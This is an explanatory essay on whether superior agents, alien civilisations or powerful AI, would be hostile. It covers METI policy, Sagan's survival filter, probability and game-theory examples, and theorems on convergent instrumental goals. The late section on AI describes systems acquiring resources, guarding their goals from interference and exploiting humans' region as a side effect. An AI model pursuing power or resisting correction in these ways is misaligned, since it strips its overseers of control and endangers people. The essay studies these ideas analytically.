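# Would a technologically superior agent be hostile? The arguments about alien civilisations and powerful AI

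## What the question asks

Since the search for alien radio signals began in the 1960s, scientists have argued over what would happen if humanity met a much stronger agent. A superior agent is a civilisation or an artificial system strong enough to decide the outcome of any conflict with humanity. Most of the arguments come from the debate about aliens, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply them to machines that may be stronger than the people who build them.

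The disagreement goes back at least to 1974, when astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send the first interstellar radio message. According to *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, a defence of such transmissions, the radio astronomer and Nobel laureate Martin Ryle responded by publicly proposing a ban on any more. The geographer Jared Diamond later called astronomers who beam signals into space "naïve, even dangerous", and Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning. Carl Sagan was more hopeful. According to Gizmodo's *What to Expect From Aliens When We Make First Contact*, he thought civilisations that had lived long enough to settle much of the galaxy would be the least likely to practise aggressive imperialism, and would have nothing to fear from us. But he also voiced concern about the risks at times.

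The question matters in practice for METI (messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence), also called Active SETI, which means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations. (SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, only looks and listens.) No policy currently limits such transmissions (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, *The Search for Technosignatures*, 2026). The International Academy of Astronautics has principles for what should follow a detection. Under the draft update that Garrett, Denning and colleagues presented in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), nobody should answer a confirmed signal before international consultations, but a footnote excludes unprompted messages. The Academy published the final version in 2026, and the chair of its SETI committee discusses it in *Beyond the Beacon* (2026).

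Opinion on METI remains split. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) reports that Doug Vakoch, who heads METI International, treats transmission as an experiment: send a signal and see whether anyone replies. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) quotes Gertz's verdict, "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical", as the most acerbic statement of the case against.

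### Help, neutrality and two kinds of harm

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) collected the scenarios that scientists and novelists had proposed and sorted them by their effect on humanity. They did not estimate probabilities, and they warned that the large number of harmful scenarios does not make harm likely. Their categories, slightly rearranged, give four outcomes.

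| Outcome | Meaning | Examples from Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Contact leaves humanity better off | Learning that we are not alone; conversation about science; advice on avoiding catastrophe |
| Neutrality | Contact leaves humanity about as well off as before | Aliens who hide or have no wish to talk; a signal with nothing useful in it |
| Hostility | The agent intends to harm us | Attack, enslavement, a strike against a future threat |
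| Harm by indifference | The agent harms us in pursuit of some other aim, without any wish to hurt | An imported disease; an invasive species; an accident with runaway machines |

The name of the last outcome fits some cases loosely, since visitors who cared about us a great deal could still carry a disease. It is harder to decide where hostility ends. Baum and colleagues count any harm that aliens knowingly choose as intentional, so they include a case from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which aliens with nothing against humans demolish Earth to make way for a hyperspace bypass. One way to draw the line is to ask whether the agent's plan would still succeed if its victims escaped unhurt. The bypass would still go ahead, so the deaths are a side effect and the case belongs under indifference. A strike meant to remove a future rival would fail if the rival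 got away, so whoever launches it intends the harm, even if they feel no hatred and their motive is self-defence.

The distinction matters in practice because threats or reassurances might change the mind of an agent that fears us, but are much less likely to influence one that has never thought about us.

### Why the stronger side's wishes matter most

Baum and colleagues conclude that if the other side is far more advanced, contact will probably go the way that side wants. Humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, perhaps so badly that civilisation would not survive. The same advantage would allow a friendly agent to help with hunger or disease. Much of the debate concerns motives because human preferences would have little effect on the outcome in either case.

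The stronger side's wishes only roughly determine how an encounter turns out. Diseases and accidents can affect the outcome without anyone intending it. An alien population may also contain factions that want different things, as humanity does, and an encounter could change course when power shifts between them. Distance limits both sides, since sending a question to a planet 50 light years away and getting an answer takes a century.

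Any visitor from another star would have better technology than humans, who cannot travel between the stars. If we only receive a signal, the argument that its senders are ahead of us rests on age. Humans have had radio for about a hundred years, in a galaxy roughly 13 billion years old where, on one estimate that Vidal and colleagues cite, three quarters of the stars in the habitable zone are older than the Sun. It would be a strange coincidence if another civilisation had reached the same stage within the same century. Civilisations behind us have no transmitters, so any that we hear are probably ahead. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) concludes that humanity is essentially the youngest communicating civilisation in the galaxy.

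Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) turned this reasoning into a model in *Contact Inequality*. They assumed that the lifetimes of technological civilisations follow an exponential distribution, with many short lives and a few very long ones. If τ is the average lifetime, the density of civilisations with lifetime L is (1/τ)e^(−L/τ). A civilisation that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be around when we look, so the density among *detected* civilisations gains a factor of L and, once normalised, becomes (L/τ²)e^(−L/τ). Detected civilisations therefore have an average lifetime of 2τ. Since we would catch each civilisation at a random point in its life, the average age of those we detect is also twice the average for the whole population.

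This is a selection effect, a bias in what we meet caused by how we come to meet it. Kipping and colleagues compare it to a walk in an old forest. Perhaps one tree in a hundred reaches a thousand years, but such trees may make up a tenth of those standing because they stand for longer than the others.

Twice the average is not necessarily older than humanity, since nobody knows the average. The model's answer depends on the longest average lifetime considered. If that upper limit exceeds about 2.7 times humanity's technological age, first contact is more likely than not to be with an older civilisation. Measured from the start of radio, the threshold is about 270 years, which is a modest assumption. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) adds the separate constraint that two-way communication requires civilisations to last more than about 3,000 years.

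Kipping and colleagues admit that the exponential curve is a guess. Their conclusion would reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged. An older civilisation is also not necessarily a more powerful one. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* accepts that aliens would almost certainly be older, but traces the belief that they would also be more advanced to popular ideas about human progress. So a visitor would almost certainly be technologically superior to us, but the sender of a signal only probably would be.

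Astronomers often measure the possible gap on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use: about 10¹⁶ watts for Type I, 10²⁶ for Type II (roughly the output of a star) and 10³⁶ for Type III (roughly that of a galaxy). Vidal and colleagues place humanity at about 0.67 and project that it will reach Type I around the year 2500 if energy use keeps growing at its present rate. A Type II civilisation would use trillions of times as much power as humans do now.

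### Four probabilities

How much humans should worry about superior agents is a separate question from how likely such an agent is to be hostile, and people who seem to disagree about one are often discussing the other. The level of worry should depend on at least four probabilities: that a superior agent exists, that it reaches us if it exists, that it is hostile if it reaches us, and that it harms us, whether or not it is hostile.

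All but the first are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing assuming that something else is true. For example, the chance that a given house burns down this year is small, but it is much higher if the kitchen is already on fire.

The Fermi paradox concerns whether aliens exist and whether they have reached us. It seems that alien life could easily arise and spread, yet we have found no sign of it. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. Some astronomers conclude that we are alone, while others suppose that civilisations spread slowly or hide, or that the search has barely begun.

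An invented example shows how the probabilities combine.

| Question | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Does a superior agent exist within range? | 1 in 1,000 |
| If it exists, does it reach us? | 1 in 100 |
| If it reaches us, is it hostile? | 1 in 2 |
| If it reaches us and is hostile, does it harm us? | 9 in 10 |
| If it reaches us and is not hostile, does it harm us anyway? | 1 in 5 |

The first two rows multiply to 1 in 100,000, the chance that anyone arrives. Given an arrival, the chance of harm is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55. The overall risk is therefore 0.55 in 100,000, or about 1 in 180,000. In this example, the overall risk is low only because an arrival is improbable, so someone who hears only that number may wrongly conclude that superior agents are safe. If a ship appeared, the risk would be 55%, and it would still be 20% if the chance of hostility were zero.

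In 2025 astronomers spotted 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the solar system from outside, and the Harvard astrophysicist Avi Loeb suggested that it might be technological and even hostile. Taylor (2026) recounts in *'We're not prepared!'* that it proved to be a comet and that other researchers criticised Loeb for speculating without evidence. Their criticism concerned whether anyone had arrived, which is a separate question from how a visitor would behave.

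Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, carried out a multiplication of this kind in earnest. He took 15,785 as an upper estimate for the number of civilisations in the galaxy and gave each a 0.0014% chance of being an invader, which makes 0.22 malicious civilisations in all. Spread over 40 billion potentially habitable planets, that puts the chance that a message to any one planet reaches an invader at about 5.5 in a trillion. (Caballero printed a figure a hundred times larger, apparently through a slip with percentages.)

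The risk is that small largely because few planets have civilisations. Caballero's inputs imply that only about one habitable planet in 2.5 million has one, so even if half of all civilisations were invaders, the risk per message would be only 1 in 5 million. His figure for hostility is much less well supported. He weighted each country's share of the invasions since 1915 by its share of military spending, divided the total by 195 countries, and then assumed the result would shrink for about 260 years in line with a recent decline in invasions. The result can't be used as the chance that a planet's inhabitants attack someone, because dividing by the number of countries makes humanity look more peaceful the more states it has, even if they fight the same wars.

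The probability of hostility refers to the agents that reach us, which may differ from civilisations in general. Those that travel could be either more peaceful or greedier than those that stay at home.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Whether to send a message depends on how much each possible outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives each outcome a payoff, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome is for a particular party. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the products gives the expected payoff. A remote chance of extinction can then outweigh a good chance of an interesting conversation. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) poses the METI question in these terms, as whether contact would bring humanity net benefit or net harm, and argues that it is undecidable.

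Some defenders of METI reply that sending a message changes little. Earth already leaks radio signals, and *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) reports their argument that distant observers could tell that Earth bears life from the sunlight it reflects. If they are right, sending a message adds little danger, even if contact itself would be very dangerous.

The other side also has choices to make, so game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. Driving on the left in Britain is one example, and silence between civilisations could be another. Suppose two civilisations each decide whether to send or only to listen. Contact is worth 3 to each, but a sender reveals its position and counts that risk as a loss of 4. If both only listen, both get 0. A civilisation that sent alone would get 3 − 4 = −1, so neither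 sends, although each would gain 3 if the other did. If the loss is only 2, a lone sender gets 3 − 2 = 1, and silence is no longer an equilibrium. *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* argues that real searches are pointless if every civilisation only listens.

How much that risk should count depends largely on how a superior agent would treat those it finds, and five positions dominate the debate. The first is that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they can reach the stars, which leaves only peaceful ones to meet. The second is that an expanding civilisation needs matter, energy and territory for almost anything it wants, and will crowd out whoever is in the way. The third, as in the "dark forest" hypothesis, is that even a civilisation that would prefer peace may strike first out of fear, because nobody can verify a stranger's intentions across light years. The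 fourth is that a superior agent would show restraint, because an attacker risks retaliation, gives up the gains from trade and may expose itself to a more advanced civilisation that is watching. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) discusses the last of these reasons. The fifth and most hopeful position is that values improve with intelligence, so a mind far beyond ours would also treat others better than we do.

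## The case that civilisations able to reach the stars are peaceful

Carl Sagan is the best-known advocate of the view that a civilisation able to travel between the stars will probably be peaceful. According to this argument, called the survival filter, an aggressive species would have destroyed itself after inventing weapons of mass destruction, before it could reach the stars. In Sagan's novel *Contact*, an alien tells the heroine that aggressive civilisations almost always destroy themselves in the long run.

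The idea goes back to his work with the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii in the 1960s. daviddarling.info's *hazards to extraterrestrial civilizations* quotes the two extremes they imagined, in which a civilisation either destroys itself or learns to live with itself within about a century of becoming able to communicate between the stars. If it survives that century, it is unlikely to destroy itself later and may last far more than a hundred million years. Counting from the first radio searches in 1960, humanity is about two thirds of the way through that century.

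Sagan later returned to the subject with William Newman. In *Galactic Civilizations*, Newman and Sagan (1978) used ecologists' mathematics of spreading animal populations to estimate how often two expanding civilisations would meet. They found that settled regions would grow slowly, so neighbours would typically meet only after about ten million years. If civilisations last for L years and neighbours typically meet after T years, the chance that a given civilisation has met another is at most about (L/T)⁴. Three of the four powers come from the volume a civilisation settles, which grows with the cube of its radius. The fourth arises because more civilisations exist at once if each lasts longer.

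With T at ten million years, a civilisation that lasts a million years has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a rival, so about 100 would do so in a galaxy with a million such civilisations. If they last only 100,000 years, the chance is 1 in 100 million and there would probably be no meetings. Newman and Sagan concluded that if civilisations outgrow warfare in their first 100,000 years or so, interstellar wars never happen.

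Peacefulness is only an assumption in this calculation. The rest of it shows that young empires would rarely meet, which is a different reason why they would not go to war. It also concerns two expanding powers, rather than one that comes across a weaker planet. Newman and Sagan thought that Earth's radar and television signals might bring an exploratory mission from the nearest civilisation within a century.

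Newman and Sagan gave reasons why old civilisations might leave others alone. No population can grow for ever, so those that last must have learned restraint. If a society abolished ageing, its members would have more to lose on a dangerous voyage, and natural selection would favour those who most wanted to go on living. Advanced civilisations might also enforce a "Codex Galactica" that forbids anyone to settle or contact inhabited planets. They offered these as possibilities and said that nobody can reliably predict how an advanced society would behave. The science fiction writer David Brin complained in *Xenology* that they were making "excuses for extraterrestrials".

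The full argument for peaceful star travellers has five steps:

1. Travel between the stars takes enormous amounts of energy.
2. Anyone who controls that much energy can turn it into a weapon able to destroy their own civilisation.
3. A civilisation that stays aggressive while it holds such weapons will eventually use them on itself.
4. Those that reach the stars have therefore always been peaceful, or have learned to be.
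5. A civilisation whose members live in peace with one another will also be peaceful towards strangers.

People who make the argument often leave out the fifth step, although the conclusion does not follow without it. *Speculations on the First Contact* comes close to stating it when it says that every civilisation that has survived its "technological adolescence" must have developed ethical rules to prolong its own life, and in doing so must have learned to let other beings evolve at their own pace. It calls the rules that such civilisations might follow towards younger ones "Lex Galactica". But rules that stop a society from destroying itself need only protect its own members.

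Sagan used arguments other than the filter to reassure the public. The Planetary Report (1983) reprints his reply to a *New York Times* editorial, which had warned that stronger civilisations on Earth preyed ruthlessly on weaker ones. He answered "Certainly" and pointed out that the main search programmes only listen. He also wrote that we do not know the motives of extraterrestrials. He thought aliens who might want to eat us would find it cheaper to synthesise human proteins at home than to pay for shipping.

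### How much the filter could show

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows what effect the filter would have if it worked. The evidence here is that a civilisation has reached the stars. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Belligerent | Peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Share that reaches the stars | 5% | 50% |
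| Civilisations that reach the stars | 25 | 250 |
| Planetary systems that each one settles | 20 | 1 |
| Systems settled in total | 500 | 250 |

Before the filter, half of all civilisations are belligerent. Afterwards, 25 of the 275 survivors are, or 1 in 11. Belligerent civilisations are a tenth as likely to survive, so the odds that a civilisation is belligerent fall from 1:1 to 1:10. This large change supports Sagan's optimism, even though some belligerent civilisations survive.

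The last two rows reverse the result. If belligerent survivors each settle 20 times as many systems as peaceful ones, they hold 500 of the 750 settled systems, so a settled system encountered at random would have a two in three chance of having belligerent owners. This is the same kind of selection effect that makes detected civilisations older than average. Most of the civilisations we would meet are belligerent whenever belligerents' advantage in spreading is greater than their disadvantage in surviving. In this example, the two balance if each belligerent survivor settles ten systems.

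Some cosmologists expect the fastest settlers to dominate. Olson (2014) assumes that most of the universe's resources will tend to end up with civilisations that practise "aggressive expansion", which need not involve violence but means that their frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of their spacecraft. Newman and Sagan rejected such fast frontiers, but still allowed that civilisations less than a million years old might rule tens or hundreds of thousands of worlds. A twentyfold difference in spread is therefore modest by the standards of this literature.

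It is much less clear that belligerent civilisations would be the ones that spread. Peaceful civilisations could settle empty systems just as fast. A warlike government might also hesitate to found colonies that could later attack it, and Drake (1985) lists this fear among possible reasons why civilisations do not colonise the galaxy. If contact comes by radio, the number of systems settled matters less than who chooses to transmit, and an aggressor might prefer to stay quiet.

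The starting figure of one half is also open to dispute. *SETI and Altruism* (2020), a dialogue on Centauri Dreams, quotes the scientists James Trefil and Michael Summers, who expect aliens to be about as warlike as humans. In their illustration, two hikers meet a hungry bear, and natural selection favours the one who can outrun the other. The science writer Keith Cooper replies in the dialogue that humans are a sample of one and may not be typical. He suggests that on a harsher planet, the species that survived might be those that worked together.

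The table also treats belligerence as a fixed trait. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2011), a dialogue between Cooper and the former US diplomat Michael Michaud, concludes from human experience that civilisations act according to circumstances and are neither hostile nor peaceful by nature. If so, a civilisation could pass the filter because war with its equals was too dangerous, then behave differently towards a weaker one.

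### Energy, weapons and accidents

The first two steps of the argument are the strongest, at least for visitors who travel fast. A ship of 1,000 tonnes moving at a tenth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of ½ × 10⁶ kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)², or about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules. That is roughly 100,000 megatons of TNT, about 2,000 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Launching the ship takes at least as much energy, and its crew could do terrible damage just by not slowing down. The physicist Paul Horowitz, writing in The Planetary Report, estimated that a starship would need as much energy as half a million years of US electricity consumption, even with a perfectly efficient matter-antimatter engine.

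Horowitz estimated that a radio message to a star 1,000 light years away would cost about a dollar a word, so a civilisation could talk to us without ever having controlled energies on that scale. The first two steps of the argument would not apply to such a civilisation. The filter could still apply if nuclear weapons and radio telescopes usually appear at about the same time, as they did on Earth, but that is an extra assumption based on one example.

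The third step is stronger for civilisations that have lasted a long time. A civilisation with a 1% chance of destroying itself each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, so very old civilisations must have greatly reduced that risk. But the filter may remove aggressive species only during a short period, between their first doomsday weapons and their first self-supporting settlements on several worlds. After that, a war that ruins one world need not end the civilisation.

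Some species would probably not last even that long. xenology.info quotes the biologist E. O. Wilson, who noted that lethal fighting, infanticide and cannibalism are far more common among hyenas, lions and langur monkeys than among humans. Wilson suspected that baboons with nuclear weapons would destroy the world within a week. This suggests the filter could remove the most violent species but let through others that still fight a great deal.

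Humans are the only example we have, and our history is weak evidence. We have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have fought many wars since then without destroying ourselves. But a species with a 1% yearly risk of doing so would have a 44% chance of surviving those 81 years, so our record is compatible with the claim that warlike species eventually destroy themselves. We would also see a record of survival if the risk had been much higher, because only survivors can examine their own history.

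Another difficulty is that the filter removes civilisations likely to destroy themselves, whether or not aggression is the cause. *Speculations on the First Contact* lists damage to the home planet's environment alongside the misuse of technology. Brin, whose essay opened a debate in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, notes that nanotechnology, synthetic biology or rebellious AI could replace nuclear war in Sagan's argument. A peaceful society could release an engineered plague by mistake. Sagan later wrote that some civilisations would perish because they were less lucky or less prudent than others.

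Accidents that strike belligerent and peaceful civilisations equally make survivors rarer without making them any more or less peaceful. If accidents destroy four out of five civilisations of each kind, in addition to the losses in the table, the survival rates fall to 1% and 10%, and 1 survivor in 11 is still belligerent. But if accidents are the main danger and war is a minor one, so that 40% of belligerent civilisations and 50% of peaceful ones survive, then 4 in 9 survivors are belligerent, which is close to the starting figure of one half.

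The truth could lie between these cases, because arms races make some accidents more likely. A state that keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes is more likely to start a war over a false alarm than one without missiles. Aggression would then lead to accidental destruction as well as deliberate war, and the filter would still select against it, though less strongly.

### Peace at home and peace abroad

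Even a perfect filter would select only for peace among a civilisation's own members, because the wars that could destroy it on its home planet are fought among its own people. Cooper points out in Centauri Dreams that a xenophobic civilisation might be at peace with its own species and malevolent towards life on other planets. A planet might also be at peace because a dictatorship had crushed all opposition.

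Conquest can produce such a peace. A state that defeats all its rivals ends the wars between them, but it may not become any gentler. Rome kept order in its provinces for long periods while its armies fought on the frontiers. A civilisation that unified its planet by conquest would pass the filter with its military traditions intact, and might go to war with the first aliens it met.

Some research suggests that societies that are more violent towards outsiders are also more violent internally. *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* draws on comparisons between human societies and reports that parents who want their sons to be brave warriors train them to be aggressive. It says this training carries over into the rest of life and leads to more homicide and assault. If the same holds on other planets, a civilisation that prepared for war against outsiders would also be more dangerous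 to itself, and so more likely to destroy itself before it reached the stars.

But the societies in these comparisons had neighbours to fight. A civilisation that has governed its whole planet for ten thousand years has had no outsiders, so it may have no tradition of warfare and no practice in tolerating strangers. Its long peace would be weak evidence of how it would treat us. In the same research, societies with more participatory politics had less internal war, which suggests that it matters how a civilisation became peaceful. One that did so by sharing power has at least some habit of considering others' interests.

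The invented example shows how much the fifth step matters. If one in five of the 250 peaceful survivors is hostile to outsiders, that adds 50 hostile civilisations to the 25 belligerent ones, and the hostile share of survivors rises from 1 in 11 to 3 in 11. Making internal war more dangerous would not bring the share back down to 1 in 11, because the 50 added civilisations have no internal wars.

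### Should anyone expect altruism?

The contributors to the 2014 Cato Unbound debate were Brin, the economist Robin Hanson, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow and Douglas Vakoch, then at the SETI Institute. Brin thought that Sagan's "political and moral motives were clear" in proposing the filter, and noted that it also conveniently explained why the sky is silent. Hanson was similarly suspicious of the wider belief in kind aliens. He blamed modern media for teaching that greed, revenge and war belong to backward cultures, so that people naturally suppose very advanced ones have left them behind. He added that Soviet researchers had assumed aliens would be communists. Baum and colleagues likewise observe that many discussions of contact assume a scenario that comes from the author's hopes and fears. None of this shows that the filter is wrong, and the same suspicion applies to people who expect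 an invasion.

Barkow argued from evolution that any species able to send signals between the stars must be social and cooperative, because solitary animals, however clever, could not accumulate the necessary knowledge. But cooperation can develop through conflict. Barkow thinks early human bands probably killed members of rival bands, and that those who cooperated best among themselves became our ancestors. Humans therefore divide easily into insiders and outsiders.

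Barkow then imagined a species whose main enemy had been another intelligent species. Its members might have evolved into "obligate xenophobes", automatically hostile to any other intelligent being and convinced that peace with aliens was insane. They might even search for signals to find enemies. Such a species is the clearest counterexample to the fifth step, since hatred of outsiders gives its members no reason to fight each other. Barkow presented it as a thought experiment and did not estimate how common it would be.

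Hanson doubted that a species' origins would matter so much after a million or a billion years. He expected very old aliens to be neither friendly nor hostile in general, but to consider in detail how humans could help or hurt them. He thought it was a mistake to measure aggression on a single scale, because people have become less violent over time but also better at judging when aggression will benefit them. They pick fewer pointless fights and are quicker to take advantage of those who can't fight back. His example was academics who are polite to their equals but write unfair reviews of rivals who can't retaliate. So aliens who treat each other well might still treat humans badly.

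Barkow replied that age does not bring wisdom. Sharks have existed for 450 million years, but a species changes only if something selects for change. People might want to breed less aggressive children, he wrote, but would not want them to be "defenseless obligate pacifists". Ancient xenophobes might just have become very efficient at extermination. Hanson answered that new technology would keep altering what it takes to survive, so selection would continue unless a civilisation took complete control of its own evolution, in which case its early character might last for ever. They never settled the point, but either view weakens Sagan's conclusion, because Barkow's implies that some old civilisations will have kept the hostility they evolved with, and Hanson's that even a friendly one is friendly only while that serves its ends.

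Brin suggested a different filter, which might favour open societies. For most of recorded history, he argued, small elites have ruled everyone else and held back science to protect their position. If most species never leave that stage, those that reach the stars would mainly be the few that learned to disperse power. Hanson objected that repressive civilisations would get there too, only later. He reckoned that a thousand doublings of an economy would produce a very advanced civilisation. This would take 15,000 years at the modern rate of one doubling every 15 years. At the rate he gave for farming societies, one doubling every thousand years, it would take a million years, which is still a very short time in the history of the galaxy.

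Vakoch, the only contributor in favour of transmitting, made a case that assumes little altruism from aliens. He thought it unclear whether older civilisations would take on the work of sending signals, so younger ones, which have more to gain from contact, might have to signal first. He also thought that anyone able to travel here would already know about us. Hanson responded that aliens must vary in how far away they are, how hard they listen and how lucky they have been, so a deliberate message could still reach some who had missed us.

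Altruism requires more than peacefulness, since a peaceful civilisation may do nothing for anyone else. Cooper considers the two main ways in which altruism evolves and finds that neither applies to contact between the stars. Animals help their relatives because they share genes, but aliens are not related to us. Animals also help others who may return the favour, but this makes little sense when the return would take centuries. He concludes that we should not count on a civilisation spending huge resources to help us.

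The absence of detected alien signals offers a little evidence about how advanced civilisations behave. Sagan and the astronomer Frank Drake originally expected them to run powerful beacons to help newcomers. Brin argues that astronomers would have found such beacons by now, so this expectation has already been disproved. One astronomer concluded from a recent survey that fewer than 1 in 1,600 stars within about 330 light years have transmitters a few times stronger than our best radar. Cooper objects that the telescopes looked at each star only briefly and could have missed a beacon that sweeps across the sky like a lighthouse. The searches so far are therefore evidence against generous neighbours who transmit continuously, but they provide very little evidence about whether silent ones are peaceful.

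Hanson also gave a rule for how friendly aliens would have to be for contact to make sense. One enemy is enough to destroy humanity, and he guessed that the loss from extermination is at least a thousand times greater than the gain from useful information. If that is right, a message is worth sending only if it is more than a thousand times as likely to bring help as destruction. He put the actual ratio below a hundred. The filter in the invented example leaves ten peaceful civilisations for each belligerent one, which is far too few even if every peaceful one sent help. But the threshold depends heavily on how valuable the help is. If advice from an older civilisation saved humanity from extinction, the gain would be about as large as the loss, and the required ratio would fall to about one.

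## The case that expansion harms whoever is in the way

A peaceful civilisation could still destroy humanity if it took the Sun's energy without regard for who was already using it. The argument for expecting this kind of harm starts from the resource motive. Matter, energy and territory are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire more. A civilisation devoted to music and one devoted to conquest would both need materials and power.

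### Why agents with different goals want the same resources

The best-known versions of the argument are about artificial intelligence, but very little in them depends on the agent being a machine. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources, use them efficiently, and protect themselves and their goals from interference. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would appear in systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

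In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, he pointed out, but most people do it because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of other things they want. Filing taxes is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" thesis holds that a few such goals, including acquiring resources, would help with a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both are true, we could guess that a superior agent wants resources without knowing anything about what it ultimately wants.

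Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest goals might not stop once it had enough, because gathering more resources would take very little effort. A civilisation that can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves from local materials and send the copies onwards, could settle a large part of the universe by building one successful probe. Almost any benefit would then justify the effort. A civilisation that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to build stronger defences around that planet, or computers to work out how best to run it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because there would always be a tiny chance of a mistake.

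Bostrom therefore expected a sphere of infrastructure to grow outwards at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe put the remaining galaxies out of reach. He made this prediction for an agent with no serious rivals. An agent with equals may find the best sites already taken, and one that is unsure whether it has equals faces strategic problems that he said nobody fully understands. His estimate that expansion would take few resources also depends on the space ahead being uninhabited.

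Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model that covers inhabited space too. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent tries to maximise its utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the final state of every region:

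U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ stays the same whatever happens there. Suppose humans live in such a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for a region that returns all the resources it takes and produces extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if the agent has the necessary resources to spare, adding a cheap lunch in our region to its other plans never lowers its utility. This is because what happens to us doesn't affect its utility, and the plan leaves it with at least as many resources to use elsewhere. If it has any use for the extra resources, its utility rises.

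Suppose an agent turns material into something it values and can get 10 units from empty regions. The human region holds another 5 units and takes 1 unit to exploit. The agent gets 10 units if it leaves us alone and 10 − 1 + 5 = 14 if it doesn't. If it places some value on our being undisturbed, it will stay away only if that value is more than 4 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise warn that a region isn't necessarily safe just because the agent cares about it to some extent. But an agent that cared nothing for us would also stay away if exploiting the region took more than 5 units, for example because we could resist. Their theorem applies only where a "cheap lunch" exists, and whether Earth would be one can't be determined from the mathematics, because it depends on engineering and defence.

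### How much follows if we don't know an agent's goals

Philosophers have questioned whether the resource motive is enough to predict behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between resources that would be useful to have and resources that would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because it would take time he would rather keep and he might well fail.

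Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Each complete way the world could go gets a random score. No world is expected to score higher than another, and knowing one world's score doesn't help predict another's. He proves that for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is as likely to prefer leaving a planet's metals in the ground as seizing them.

When there are more than two options, the agent does have some biases. It leans towards acts with more predictable results. In many decisions it also leans towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that leave it more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent sees a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so the agent waits nine times out of ten.

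Gallow shows that keeping options open isn't always the same as gathering resources. In his example, an agent can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and it gets to choose again only if it plays and survives. A bias towards having further choices makes the agent more likely to pull the trigger.

Gallow disagrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares largely because they make different assumptions about what an agent's desires concern. Gallow allows desires about anything, including the agent's own acts, so his agent may dislike having taken a planet as easily as it may like what it could build there. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model cares only about outcomes, and extra resources can only add to the outcomes it can bring about. Their assumption seems closer to the truth for an evolved civilisation, since its members would have bodies to feed and things to build. Gallow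 is still right that nobody can work out how likely an agent is to seize a particular planet without knowing what it would have to give up to do so and what else it could do instead.

David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is sceptical of all theorems of this kind, including Benson-Tilsen and Soares's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that they rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings, such as the assumption of separate regions. He sets out a more general version with random goals and concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that knowing this often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. For example, an agent might have to choose between a desert with plenty of sunlight and an ocean full of fish. Each allows some things that the other doesn't, so we can't say which gives more power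 until we know what the agent wants.

The difficulty shrinks when one option would give the agent close to absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can bring about its favourite, whatever that is. This exception matters a great deal here because a superior agent could have close to absolute power over Earth. Its power over the galaxy would be much less complete if it had rivals there.

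### How soon growth reaches the stars

A civilisation would not need unusual ambitions to want the whole output of a star. Steady growth would be enough. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by 1% a year, the time it takes to close that gap is

ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1.01) ≈ 30.6 / 0.00995 ≈ 3,100 years.

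| Human energy use would equal | Watts | Years from now at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 900 |
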